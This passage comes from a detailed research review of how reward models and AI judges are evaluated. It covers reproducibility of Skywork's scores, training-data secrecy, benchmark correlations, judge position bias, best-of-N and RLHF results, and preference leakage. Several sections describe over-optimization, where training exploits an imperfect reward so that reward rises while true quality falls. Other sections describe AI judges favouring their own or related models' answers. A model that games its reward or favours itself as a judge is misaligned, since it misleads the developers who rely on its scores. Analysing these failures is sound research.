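| Training code and settings, plus the data | retrain without one component, or with other seeds | whether the gain carries over to other uses |
| Verdict on each test item | run paired tests, average the scores differently | whether the stated model produced the verdicts |

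### Rerunning Skywork's scores

Skywork published the weights of its second series of reward models, and the scores it reports closely match those in Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 results. Of the four Skywork models from this series listed there, three have exactly the same headline score, including the main 8B model at 84.1. The fourth differs by 0.2 points, nearly all of it from one or two prompts in Precise Instruction Following.

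Skywork's highest score on that benchmark, 86.5 for the experimental model, isn't in their table. But Zhilin Wang, who wrote *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, measured 82 percent for the experimental model on JudgeBench, close to the 81.7 percent that Skywork's category scores imply. On the 154 Knowledge pairs, Wang's results for three models in the series differ from Skywork's by one, one and three pairs.

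A successful rerun confirms only the reported score, and it would succeed just as easily if the model had memorized the test. Wang also used the weights to try altered questions, but that indirect test couldn't show what the model had trained on.

Readers can't check a score on a private test, even if they have the model's weights. Liu and colleagues report that their main 8B model agrees with human judgments on 81.2 percent of an internal set of preference pairs, compared with 74.3 percent for GPT-4o. They don't give the size of the set, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. Rivals can't train on a private set, which is an advantage. But if the same annotators labelled both this set and Skywork's training data, some of the agreement could reflect the annotators' shared habits.

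### The status of Skywork's second dataset

Skywork published the 80,000 preference pairs behind its first series of reward models. Without that release, Nathan Lambert probably wouldn't have found the overlap with RewardBench, and Skywork wouldn't have corrected the data.

For the second series, by contrast, Wang wrote in July 2025 that Skywork had not released the training data and had no current plans to do so. Skywork announced the series that month as a milestone for open-source reward models, with links to the models, code and paper. On the paper's Hugging Face page, one reader asked Liu and colleagues whether they would release the dataset, and another asked for the data or the code that produced it. Neither request had a visible reply as of May 2026. The revised paper mentions a license file, a list of sources and a usage guide for the dataset, which sounds like preparation for a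 release, but it doesn't link to the data. It is unclear whether Skywork has released the data since July 2025.

Liu and colleagues took their pairs from more than 40 public collections and didn't generate new answers, so most of the text should already be available. Only Skywork knows which pairs it kept and which labels it swapped. Outsiders could still get an upper limit on the overlap by searching the public collections for benchmark questions. The limit would be loose, because matches with the benchmarks are common in sources such as Preference 700K, and Skywork reports filtering them out.

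Skywork credits its human-guided curation for how well its models do, but outsiders also cannot test this directly without the curated data. One test would be to train the same base model twice on the same pairs, once with the original labels and once with Skywork's. The base models are public, and the paper gives the main settings, such as a batch size of 10,240 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶.

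Skywork's annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the paper's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per label, recreating this human part of the curation would cost $8,000 to $82,000, excluding language models and GPUs. A well-funded laboratory could afford this, but its annotators would produce different labels, so a failure to match Skywork's scores would be hard to interpret.

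### Do benchmarks reward secrecy?

Wang argues that leaderboards give developers a reason to hide their data, and compares the situation to the "market for lemons" that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. Suppose half of used cars are worth $10,000 and half $4,000, and only sellers know which are which. Buyers will offer no more than the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only the bad cars, the lemons, stay on the market.

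A developer who trains a model on test questions will probably be caught if they publish the training data, but is much less likely to be caught if they publish only the weights. If a leaderboard ranks both kinds of release in the same way, honest developers who publish their data lose their places to less honest rivals, and Wang fears that they may give up. RewardBench's warning flag for contaminated models could make this worse. Contamination is easiest to find when people can search the training data, so a developer can avoid the flag by keeping the data private.

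Wang has a stake in this argument, which is a reason to examine it closely but doesn't make it wrong. Wang led *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public Nvidia dataset of more than 40,000 human-labelled samples. Reward models trained on it reached 82.4 percent on RM-Bench and 73.7 percent on JudgeBench, top results at the time. Skywork's main 8B model, trained on unpublished data, then scored 92.8 percent on RM-Bench.

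Developers can have good reasons to keep data private. For example, a license may let a company train on a dataset but not republish it. This doesn't seem to be the obstacle for Skywork, because Liu and colleagues write that their sources' licenses permit redistribution. Skywork also used commercial language models to help label the data, and those models' terms of use could be a separate obstacle, but the paper doesn't discuss them.

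Privacy is a weak reason to withhold the dataset. Skywork's scan for personal information flagged about 28,000 samples, or 0.07 percent of the dataset, and rated 4,739 of them as moderately or highly sensitive. More than 93 percent of those 4,739 contained only indirect identifiers, such as an age or a fictional username, which leaves at most about 330 with anything more direct. Skywork could delete every flagged sample before releasing the rest.

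The commercial reason is stronger, and Wang accepts that some developers have business reasons for secrecy. Uploading the files would give rivals the result of nine months of annotation. Skywork has probably given up part of that advantage already by releasing the finished models, which rivals can use to label their own data. A company can reasonably want to keep the rest, but withholding the files still makes the score harder to check.

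The comparison with used cars is imperfect, because anyone can try a reward model with public weights for free. A company can test the model on its own private preference pairs before relying on it, which protects users much better than a quick inspection protects a car buyer. Private testing is less helpful to researchers who compete for publications and leaderboard places, which depend on the public score.

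Withholding training data makes cheating less likely to be caught and harder to prove. If the training set is published, anyone can check whether it contains a test question. If it is hidden, a new benchmark can still expose a model that had learned the old ones, as Wang's own test suggests, but this kind of evidence is usually ambiguous.

Akerlof's market can also recover if sellers of good cars offer warranties. Publishing data is a similar signal, because it carries little risk for an honest developer and a lot for a dishonest one. It helps only if readers and leaderboards give credit for it, so Wang proposes labelling models as open or closed.

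The prediction that open developers will leave remains untested. *HelpSteer3-Preference* shows that at least one large company was still publishing competitive data in 2025, and Ai2 released reward models alongside RewardBench 2. Skywork published its first dataset, had to correct it, and then didn't release the second with its models, which fits Wang's account. But the second dataset is about 325 times as large and took far more work, which would be reason enough to keep it private. Wang is right about the incentive, but there is no good evidence yet of how much it has changed what developers do.

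### How often released code reproduces a result

Even when researchers publish their code, other people can't always get the same numbers. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they can, starting with the 742 papers selected as Spotlights at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 241 had code and weren't purely theoretical. *ReproBridge* drew 50 of the 241 at random and dropped 14: six because code or other materials were unavailable, four because they needed too much computing power, and four because they depended on closed models.

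From the main tables of the other 36 papers, they took 1,463 scores that the papers' authors had reported for their own methods. The plan called for five people, with help from AI coding agents, to reproduce each score on separate servers. A published score counted as reproduced if it fell within

x̄ ± max(3.04 s, 0.01 |x̄|),

where x̄ is the mean of the five new scores and s is their standard deviation.

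| Outcome | Scores | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced, with five similar scores | 701 | 47.9% |
| Reproduced, with widely varying scores | 328 | 22.4% |
| Code ran, but the published score didn't match | 183 | 12.5% |
| Missing files, software conflicts or faulty code | 186 | 12.7% |
| Too much computing power needed, or restricted access | 65 | 4.4% |

The overall success rate of 70.3 percent is probably too optimistic for papers in general. If the 14 dropped papers had contributed as many scores on average as the others and none had been reproducible, the rate would be about 51 percent. The rule for counting a score as reproduced is also lenient when results are noisy. With a standard deviation of 1 point, a published score can be 3 points too high and still pass, although correcting an error of that size could erase a typical lead over a rival.

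The study also leaves out baselines and separate ablations, so it measures whether a method gets roughly its reported score, but not whether it beats competing methods or why. Of the 1,029 reproduced scores, 398 required only an evaluation, often of a model the authors had already trained.

Much of the information missing from a code release is practical knowledge about how to run the code. Four AI models given only the paper and the original code reproduced an average of 76.4 percent of the scores that people had already reproduced. With repaired code, a working software environment, launch scripts and a written guide, the average rose to 92.6 percent. The weaker models improved the most, which suggests that the stronger ones had already been filling in missing steps on their own.

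In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected complaints from GitHub, where researchers commonly publish code, and found 7,553 reported problems with 1,149 papers from NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026. They sorted the problems into immediate crashes, late crashes, silently wrong setups and silently wrong numbers. Silently wrong setups made up 52 to 59 percent of the problems in each group of papers. Such setups are more dangerous than crashes because a user may get a believable score from the wrong experiment.

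The study can't give a failure rate, since it includes only papers with at least one complaint, and popular code attracts more complaints. But it shows that checking released code has become cheap. For an average of $1.26 per run, GPT-5.5 read a paper and its code, without running the code, and listed likely problems. For 89.7 percent of the ICLR 2026 papers, its first ten findings included something related to a problem that a user had reported, and for 59.7 percent they included an exact match. These figures may be somewhat too high because GPT-5.5 also judged the matches. The reported false-positive rate of 3.5 percent covers only problems that GPT-5.5 still reported after someone had fixed them, so it doesn't show how many of the other findings were wrong.

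Neither study appears to give separate figures for reward models or alignment research, and there seems to be no published reproduction rate for such papers. The general rates are a poor substitute because rerunning a published reward model on a fixed benchmark is probably easier than reproducing the average machine-learning experiment, and repeating a full RLHF run is probably harder.

Code can also reveal that a paper describes its method incorrectly. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 methods for training robot hands and, where the code was public, compared the reward function in the paper with the one in the code. The two didn't always match. These functions are handwritten formulas, for instance to reward a robot for turning a cube the right way, so this doesn't show how often papers on reward models contain such errors. But those papers have similar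 details that a reader can't verify from the text, such as the exact data filter, the settings of the loss function and the template that formats each conversation.

### Judges that change or disappear

Researchers often use an AI judge through a company's interface, where they choose a model by name and the company decides which version runs. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, warn that companies can change the model behind a name without notice. Two papers written six months apart may both name "gpt-4o" but have used different models. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore want papers to report the date of each run, though they don't measure how often such changes happen.

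They also checked what 12 well-known benchmark papers disclose. Only two gave full details of how they ran the models, including the exact model, its settings and the run date. One person scored every paper in a single pass, and the papers introduce tests of language models and AI agents rather than of judges, so the result is only a rough guide to papers that use AI judges.

A version name can matter even when the overall score hardly changes. Skywork's paper lists a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, dated April 17, at 77.2 on RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues list Gemini 2.5 Flash, without a date, at 77.7. The undated model scores 4.1 points higher on Math and 2.6 points lower on Focus. Some of this could be noise, but readers can see from the date that the two papers may have tested different models. They would have had no reason to suspect this if both papers had used the short name.

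If a company withdraws a model that a result depends on, nobody outside the company can repeat the result, even with the complete code and every prompt. Skywork's curation has this problem, since its labelling used commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 with web search. Publishing the pipeline code would not let anyone recreate the labels exactly, because the models and the search results will have changed. The finished dataset would therefore be more useful to outsiders than the code that produced it.

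If a judge's verdict on every answer is saved, other researchers can recalculate the win rate, run paired tests and ask people to check a sample of the verdicts, even after the judge is no longer available. But they can't add a new chatbot to the comparison, because they would need the same judge to grade its answers.

An open-weight judge avoids most of this trouble because anyone can keep a copy. OpenRS, for example, got its leading scores with open-weight models. Researchers with the same prompts and settings could rerun it years from now and should expect only small differences from software and random sampling.

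## Whether a top score carries over to other tests and to training

Saved verdicts and public weights let other people confirm a score, but the score still measures performance on only one fixed list of questions. Developers want reward models for work outside that list, such as judging new kinds of answers, picking the best of several answers or training a chatbot. A benchmark score is more useful for some of these jobs than for others.

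### From one reward-model benchmark to another

Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that a rise from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench doesn't reliably bring gains elsewhere. Scores on RewardBench and the newer benchmarks generally rose together, but there were exceptions. For example, ArmoRM, which extends an earlier reward model called FsfairX, scores higher than FsfairX on RewardBench (90.4 vs. 84.7) but slightly lower on average across the six other benchmarks (63.5 vs. 64.6).

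Liu and colleagues call the correlations between the benchmarks weak. A Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that a high score on one test doesn't help predict the score on the other. The table gives the correlations with RewardBench, calculated from scores that Liu and colleagues published for 24 reward models older than Skywork's second series.

| Benchmark | Correlation with RewardBench |
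|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.87 |
| PPE, correctness half | 0.49 |
| JudgeBench | 0.42 |
| RM-Bench | 0.39 |
| RMB | 0.05 |
| PPE, human half | −0.03 |

RewardBench scores carry over well only to the benchmark's successor. Their correlation with the average of the other five benchmarks is 0.31. With 24 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.40 to be distinguishable from zero, and the real threshold is higher because many of these models share training data.

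Even the link between scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 may be weaker for the models that developers promote. Malik and colleagues found that the two scores agreed more closely for reward models they had trained themselves than for other developers' models. They see this as a possible sign that the other developers had tuned their models to the original RewardBench.

QRM-Gemma-2-27B greatly lowers the two lowest correlations. It scores 94.4 on RewardBench and 76.7 on RewardBench 2, where it ranks eighth in Malik and colleagues' table, but only 52.3 on PPE's human half and 53.4 on RMB. Scores that low could come from a software problem or a real weakness. Without this model, the two correlations rise to 0.17 and 0.19 but are still very weak.

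A RewardBench score can also understate how well a model does on other benchmarks. The smallest model in Skywork's second series, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 8.6 points lower on RewardBench than the 27-billion-parameter model that led the leaderboard in October 2024. But it averages 2.0 points higher on the other six benchmarks.

### Judges that change places

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI judges across benchmarks. It tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, and collected about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs. The judges compared pairs of answers from RewardBench, JudgeBench and a set of 2,391 human expert comparisons from MT-Bench. Some runs repeated the same comparison three to five times, and others reversed the order of the answers.

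They ranked the judges by Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement with the correct labels and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The table shows the ranks of five judges, with kappa in brackets.

| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench | MT-Bench |
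|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 (0.841) | 1 (0.898) | 1 (0.511) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 (0.875) | 4 (0.879) | 2 (0.489) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13 (0.545) | 12 (0.826) | 3 (0.486) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 (0.283) | 17 (0.769) | 5 (0.465) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 5 (0.715) | 10 (0.834) | 17 (0.430) |

Llama 3.3 70B moves 15 places in the detailed results, although the abstract gives the largest shift as 14. Eleven of the 21 judges move by at least four places. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro stays in the top three on every benchmark in Norman and colleagues' table, although they write that two judges do.

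Despite these shifts, judges rank similarly on JudgeBench and RewardBench, with a rank correlation of 0.89, calculated from the published ranks. MT-Bench rankings match less well, correlating at about 0.5 with each of the other two. All 21 judges fall within 13.5 points of kappa on MT-Bench, so neighbouring judges are less than a point apart on average, and noise alone could reorder many of them. On JudgeBench the range is 60.4 points. Llama's fall is more than noise, because it scores close to the other judges on MT-Bench but far behind most of them on JudgeBench.

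Ties probably explain some of the remaining difference. The human experts could call two MT-Bench answers equally good, while in the other two benchmarks one answer is always better. Norman and colleagues report that simple agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 points and attribute this to chance agreement, but chance can't account for most of the gap. If the three labels are equally common, 85 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78, not the 0.48 they report. Their agreement figure excludes comparisons that people labelled as ties, while kappa apparently includes them. A judge's rank on MT-Bench therefore depends partly on how well it recognizes ties, which the other benchmarks don't test. Claude Sonnet 4 is 13th by kappa but would be sixth by agreement without ties.

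A judge can also be unreliable even if it gives the same verdict every time it sees the same input. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of the judges tested, 0.992 out of 1. But when Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, it changed its verdict on 18.9 percent of MT-Bench pairs and 36.7 percent of JudgeBench pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 on MT-Bench, and it changed its verdict on 12.2 percent of pairs there and 21.9 percent on JudgeBench. High repeatability is unsurprising because the judges ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output.

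Norman and colleagues call this a consistency-bias paradox, which they define as repeatability above 0.95 combined with a position bias above 0.10. They measure position bias as the distance between 50 percent and the share of verdicts for the answer shown first, and report 0.192 for Qwen and 0.125 for Gemini. These figures look about twice too large. If a judge changes 18.9 percent of its verdicts when the order changes, the share for the first answer can differ from 50 percent by at most about 9.5 points, unless ties affect the count. Halving both figures would put both judges under the 0.10 threshold. The practical warning still holds, because a judge that changes a third of its JudgeBench verdicts when the order changes isn't reliable on those questions, however repeatable it is.

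In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between two other kinds of reliability. They had judges compare RewardBench 2 answers with either an exact copy or a worse answer of similar length. On 102 items, Qwen2.5-32B never preferred one copy to the other. It picked the better answer 82.4 percent of the time under neutral instructions but only 58.8 percent under strict ones, with ties counted as misses. In a larger test, another judge met the thresholds for both checks overall but picked the better answer in only 58 of 154 pairs about following precise instructions, so its overall result was a poor guide to its performance on that task.

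### Picking the best of several answers

Benchmark scores carry over best to best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had a language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each question from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it rated highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87.

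If the 113 reward models were independent, the 95 percent interval for the correlation would run from 0.82 to 0.91. The true uncertainty is larger because many are variants that Malik and colleagues trained with similar data and methods. The models also vary widely in quality, which makes a high correlation more likely than it would be among a few leading models.

Among the benchmark's domains, Factuality scores correlated most strongly with the overall result. Math scores predicted well how good a model was at picking mathematics and programming answers. Focus and Ties scores had weaker correlations, probably because none of the seven tests measures those skills directly.

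Pairwise accuracy can still mislead a developer who wants only the top answer. Suppose a reward model ranks 16 answers perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. It gets 105 of the 120 pairs right, an accuracy of 87.5 percent, but best-of-16 sampling picks the worst answer. RewardBench 2 reduces this problem by having models pick the best of four answers instead of the better of two.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

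Training is a harder test, because the reward model's scores change how a chatbot behaves. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, the paper that introduced PPE, trained nine chatbots from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, changing only the reward model. The original Llama model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored all of them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen answer in a preference pair. The rejected answer came from a randomly drawn rank, which was the same for every reward model.

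They then trained the chatbots with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely without scoring any new answers. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the resulting chatbots over six days in September 2024. The RewardBench scores in the table come from Liu and colleagues. The accuracies on PPE's hard prompts come from *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, in which Frick, Li and colleagues summarize the study.

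| Reward model | RewardBench | Agreement with human votes, hard prompts | Arena score of the trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | not listed | 66.6 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | not listed | 64.6 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 87.6 | 62.1 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.0 | 59.1 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 90.4 | 60.6 | 1189 |
| None (the original chatbot) | | | 1178 |
| Skywork 8B, first series | 92.5 | 62.4 | 1176 |
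| Skywork 27B, first series | 93.8 | 56.6 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 61.0 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | not listed | 59.3 | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The best trained chatbot leads the original by 38 points, enough to win about 55 percent of votes against it. Neither Skywork model produced a detectable improvement, although the larger one led RewardBench the following month. Among the six reward models with a RewardBench score in the table, the correlation between that score and the Arena result is −0.84.

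Frick and colleagues also report a negative correlation with RewardBench among top models, so RewardBench scores couldn't be used to identify the most useful of these six reward models. The result doesn't mean that a high score makes a reward model worse, because six models are too few to establish a general pattern and their scores lie within about six points of each other.

PPE did better, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between its accuracy on human votes and the Arena results. With nine models, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The correlation is also the best of at least 74 combinations of metric and category tried on the same nine models, so it is subject to the winner's curse.

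The correlation also depends heavily on the two Athene reward models, which several of the same researchers had built. For the hard prompts in the table, it falls from 0.71 with all nine models to 0.28 without those two. PPE had a further advantage because its human votes and the votes that decided the outcome both came from Chatbot Arena. A developer whose users resemble Arena's visitors can reasonably rely on the correlation, but it may be weaker for other users.

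Across the nine models, the ability to rank chatbots had almost no correlation with the training result. The larger Skywork model ordered 20 existing chatbots almost exactly as people did. Its rank correlation of 0.95 on the hard prompts was the highest of the nine, but its accuracy on individual pairs from the same prompts was the lowest. These results make sense because errors on single answers can cancel out when averaged over thousands of votes, but DPO learns from each pair separately.

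Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's lower category scores predicted the outcome of training better than its average did, raising the correlation to 0.80. They suggest this is because training can exploit any weak area. They acknowledge that their results cover only one starting chatbot and one training method.

### A high score with the wrong starting model

Malik and colleagues ran a similar experiment with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. Unlike in DPO, the language model keeps writing new answers during training, and the reward model scores them. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models and measured the average score on nine tests. Before this training, the model scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3.

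RewardBench 2 helped identify poor reward models but not the best one. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models, roughly equal to the DPO version. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from several settings for each reward model, which may have narrowed the differences between the language models somewhat.

A high benchmark score was a poor guide to training results when the reward model and the language model had different origins. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often failed to improve Tulu, even when they had top benchmark scores and even though both models come from the same Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in their later training. Performance also dropped when the reward model had learned only from Skywork's data but the PPO prompts came from Tulu's. Changing one of the training settings didn't remove the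 gap, and other benchmarks also failed to predict it. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

That advice is sensible for PPO with a setup like theirs, but a mismatch isn't always harmful. In Frick and colleagues' study, InternLM2-7B-Reward, which has a different base model, improved a Llama chatbot more than ArmoRM did, although ArmoRM is built on Llama. The two studies differ in the algorithm, the starting model and the measure of success, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict.

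*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers more optimistic evidence. Its benchmark, MRMBench, tests whether a small classifier can read qualities such as harmlessness and correctness from a reward model's internal state. The researchers trained ten reward models and used each for PPO on the same Llama model. For every quality they tested, benchmark scores and training results had a correlation above 0.8. But the ten reward models differed only in the amount of training data, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs, and in which of two Llama models they started from. More data probably improves both the benchmark score and the training result. Predicting that a reward model trained on eight times as much data will do better is much easier than choosing between rival developers' models.

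### What accuracy leaves out

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain mathematically why an accurate reward model can be bad for training. RLHF adjusts a language model to increase

average reward − λ × (distance from the starting model),

where λ sets how strongly training discourages large changes. In the simplest case, each possible answer y has its own adjustable number that determines its probability p(y). Ignoring the distance term, the reward pushes that number up or down by

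p(y) × (r(y) − average reward),

where r(y) is the answer's reward. The push depends on how far the reward is from the average, but accuracy depends only on the order.

Suppose a language model is equally likely to write any of four answers. One reward model scores them, from worst to best, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. All six pairs are in the right order, so its accuracy is 100 percent. A second reward model scores the same answers −0.8, 0.2, 0.0 and 0.9, which puts one pair in the wrong order and lowers accuracy to 83 percent. In training, the push toward the best answer is its probability times the difference between its score and the average score. That is 0.25 × 0.015, or about 0.004, with the first reward model and 0.25 × 0.825, or about 0.21, with the second, so the push is 55 times as strong with the less accurate reward model.

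Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. If V is the average variance of the rewards for answers that the starting model is likely to write, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

V^(−1/3).

A variance 100 times smaller therefore makes this minimum about 4.6 times larger. Developers usually rescale rewards before training, which solves the problem when a reward model's scores are all close together. Rescaling doesn't help when the reward model separates most answers well but gives similar scores to the answers that the language model being trained tends to write.

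They also prove that, for any starting model, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it much faster. The proof doesn't show that such cases are common. It also relies on the simplified model with a separate number for each answer and on exact calculations that real training only approximates. Still, the effect appeared in experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, where a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance did worse than less accurate ones.

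The variance depends on which answers the language model writes, so a reward model can suit one language model and not another. This could partly explain the mismatches that Malik and colleagues found. Variance may also help explain why benchmark scores predicted best-of-N results better than PPO results, since best-of-N uses only the order of the reward model's scores. It can't explain the weak results of Skywork's first series in Frick and colleagues' study, because the preference pairs in that study also depended only on the order.

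The reward model's errors in judging the chatbot's own answers are a more likely explanation there. A benchmark often pairs answers from different language models, while training compares answers from one model. PPE's correctness half imitates training by sampling 32 answers per question from the same model. On its pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, Skywork's first 27-billion-parameter model was right 56 percent of the time, compared with 93.8 percent on RewardBench. PPE's questions are also harder, so the change in how the pairs were made explains only part of the drop.

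These errors matter more as training continues, because training makes highly scored answers more common whether or not the score is right. The result is called over-optimization, where the reward keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. A fixed set of answers can't fully reveal this, since it doesn't contain the unusual answers that training will find. For this reason, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) questions whether accuracy on a fixed set predicts performance after training. In discussing earlier work, it also notes that optimizing an imperfect reward can make true performance worse.

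Best-of-N sampling can reveal over-optimization early, with little compute. As N grows, the sample is more likely to include a correct answer, but also more likely to include a wrong one that the reward model overrates. In Frick and colleagues' programming test, many reward models picked worse answers as N increased. Two of the nine reward models they used for training rated the incorrect program above the correct one in more than half the pairs. Training with one of these, InternLM2-7B-Reward, still produced the third-best chatbot, perhaps because programming made up only a small part of Arena visitors' requests.

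Skywork's second series does much better on this check. Liu and colleagues report that all eight models keep picking better answers as N grows on all five tests in PPE's correctness half, except for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on a set of graduate-level science questions.

### Skywork's own training test

When Skywork had only benchmark results, critics could object that nobody had shown its second series to be useful for training. In an appendix to the revised paper, Liu and colleagues address this by using reinforcement learning to train two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with two reward models from each Skywork series. They evaluated the trained models on MT-Bench, WildBench and two versions of Arena-Hard. The last two columns give the average over these four tests.

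| Reward model | Mean of seven benchmarks | RewardBench | Trained Llama | Trained Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | | | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| First series, 8B, version 0.2 | 69.1 | 93.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| First series, 27B, version 0.2 | 71.2 | 94.3 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Second series, Qwen3-4B | 77.8 | 93.4 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Second series, Llama 8B | 85.8 | 96.4 | 40.9 | 52.3 |
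| None (official chatbot version) | | | 40.2 | 51.2 |

The four reward models rank in the same order on all four tests and for both language models, and this order matches their average scores over seven benchmarks. On RewardBench alone, the second series' 4-billion-parameter model would have ranked behind the first series' 27-billion-parameter model. The results also agree with Frick and colleagues' finding that the first series did little to improve a Llama model. But even the first series helped Qwen considerably, so the benefit depends on the language model being trained.

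The best reward model for Qwen was the one built on Llama, which is further evidence that different origins aren't always a problem. But it also had a much higher benchmark score than the reward model built on Qwen3, so the mismatch may still have hurt its performance.

The evidence of an improvement over Skywork's first series is convincing, but the evidence for its size is less so, because Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs or margins of error and all four tests rely on AI judges. Their claim to beat the official chatbots is much weaker. The average leads are only 0.7 points for Llama and 1.1 for Qwen, and on the older Arena-Hard the trained Llama scores 20.8, below the official version's 24.9.

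The choice of prompts may have favored the second series. Liu and colleagues took the training prompts from their own pool of preference data, which also supplied the second series' training data. Malik and colleagues found that such a match between prompts can matter a great deal. The comparison also includes no reward models from other developers, so it shows that Skywork improved on its earlier work, but not that its reward models are the best available for training.

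The human evaluation in the same appendix is the private test on which the main 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o. It tested the reward models, not the chatbots trained with them. The 1.7-billion-parameter model agreed with people 71.0 percent of the time, compared with 74.3 percent for GPT-4o, although its average score on the seven public benchmarks is higher, at 75.2 to GPT-4o's 70.4.

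## Whether alignment gains measured by AI judges hold up

Most evidence for new alignment methods, including Skywork's training test, relies on AI judges to decide whether the trained chatbots improved. Even an accurate count of wins can mislead readers, because the judge may favor a chatbot for reasons that users don't care about, or the older method in the comparison may have been badly tuned.

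### Judges that share a model's tastes

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced MT-Bench in 2023, compared judges' verdicts with human votes. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10 percent higher than people did, and Claude v1 about 25 percent higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself. Zheng and colleagues considered their data too limited to establish a general bias.

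Researchers can avoid self-preference by using a different model as the judge, but they may still run into preference leakage, where the judge is related to the model that produced the training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small language model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

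For each student, let W be its win rate according to the judge that wrote its training data, V its win rate according to the other judge, and m the average of W and V. The leakage score is the average of

(W − m) / m

over the two students in a pair. If m is 50 percent, the score equals the gap between W and V. A score of 23.6 percent then means that a student wins 61.8 percent of the time with the related judge and 38.2 percent with the other one.

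| The two data writers, also the judges | Leakage score, Mistral 7B students | Leakage score, Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large in the two pairs that include Gemini and almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama, perhaps because those two judges have similar preferences. The score can show that two judges' preferences differ, but not which judge is right.

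Leakage falls as the judge becomes less closely related to the model that wrote the training data. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 8.9 percent when the judges were close relatives of those models (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 2.8 percent when they were older relatives. Leakage also depends on the training method. The score was 5.2 percent when GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between existing answers and the students learned from those choices through DPO. Many alignment papers use this method, so the 23.6 percent figure probably overstates the problem for them.

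The students seem to pick up their teacher's style. Judges couldn't reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to identify which of three students wrote an answer was right 82.4 percent of the time. In a later test, Li and colleagues had another language model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic features, which cut leakage between the GPT and Gemini judges from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Changing only the wording cut it to 11.2 percent.

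Another test compared GPT-4's verdicts with human labels on pairs where one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4-related data, such as Vicuna. GPT-4's rate of errors favoring the related model was 17.8 points higher than its rate of errors against it. This is better evidence of bias than a disagreement between two AI judges, since people provided the labels. Changing the judge's prompt didn't help, but a statistical correction fitted on separate examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

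The effect on a real leaderboard is less certain. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2 than on Chatbot Arena, where people vote, and GPT-4 Preview ranked one place higher. Four models are too few to separate leakage or self-preference from the many other differences between the two leaderboards.

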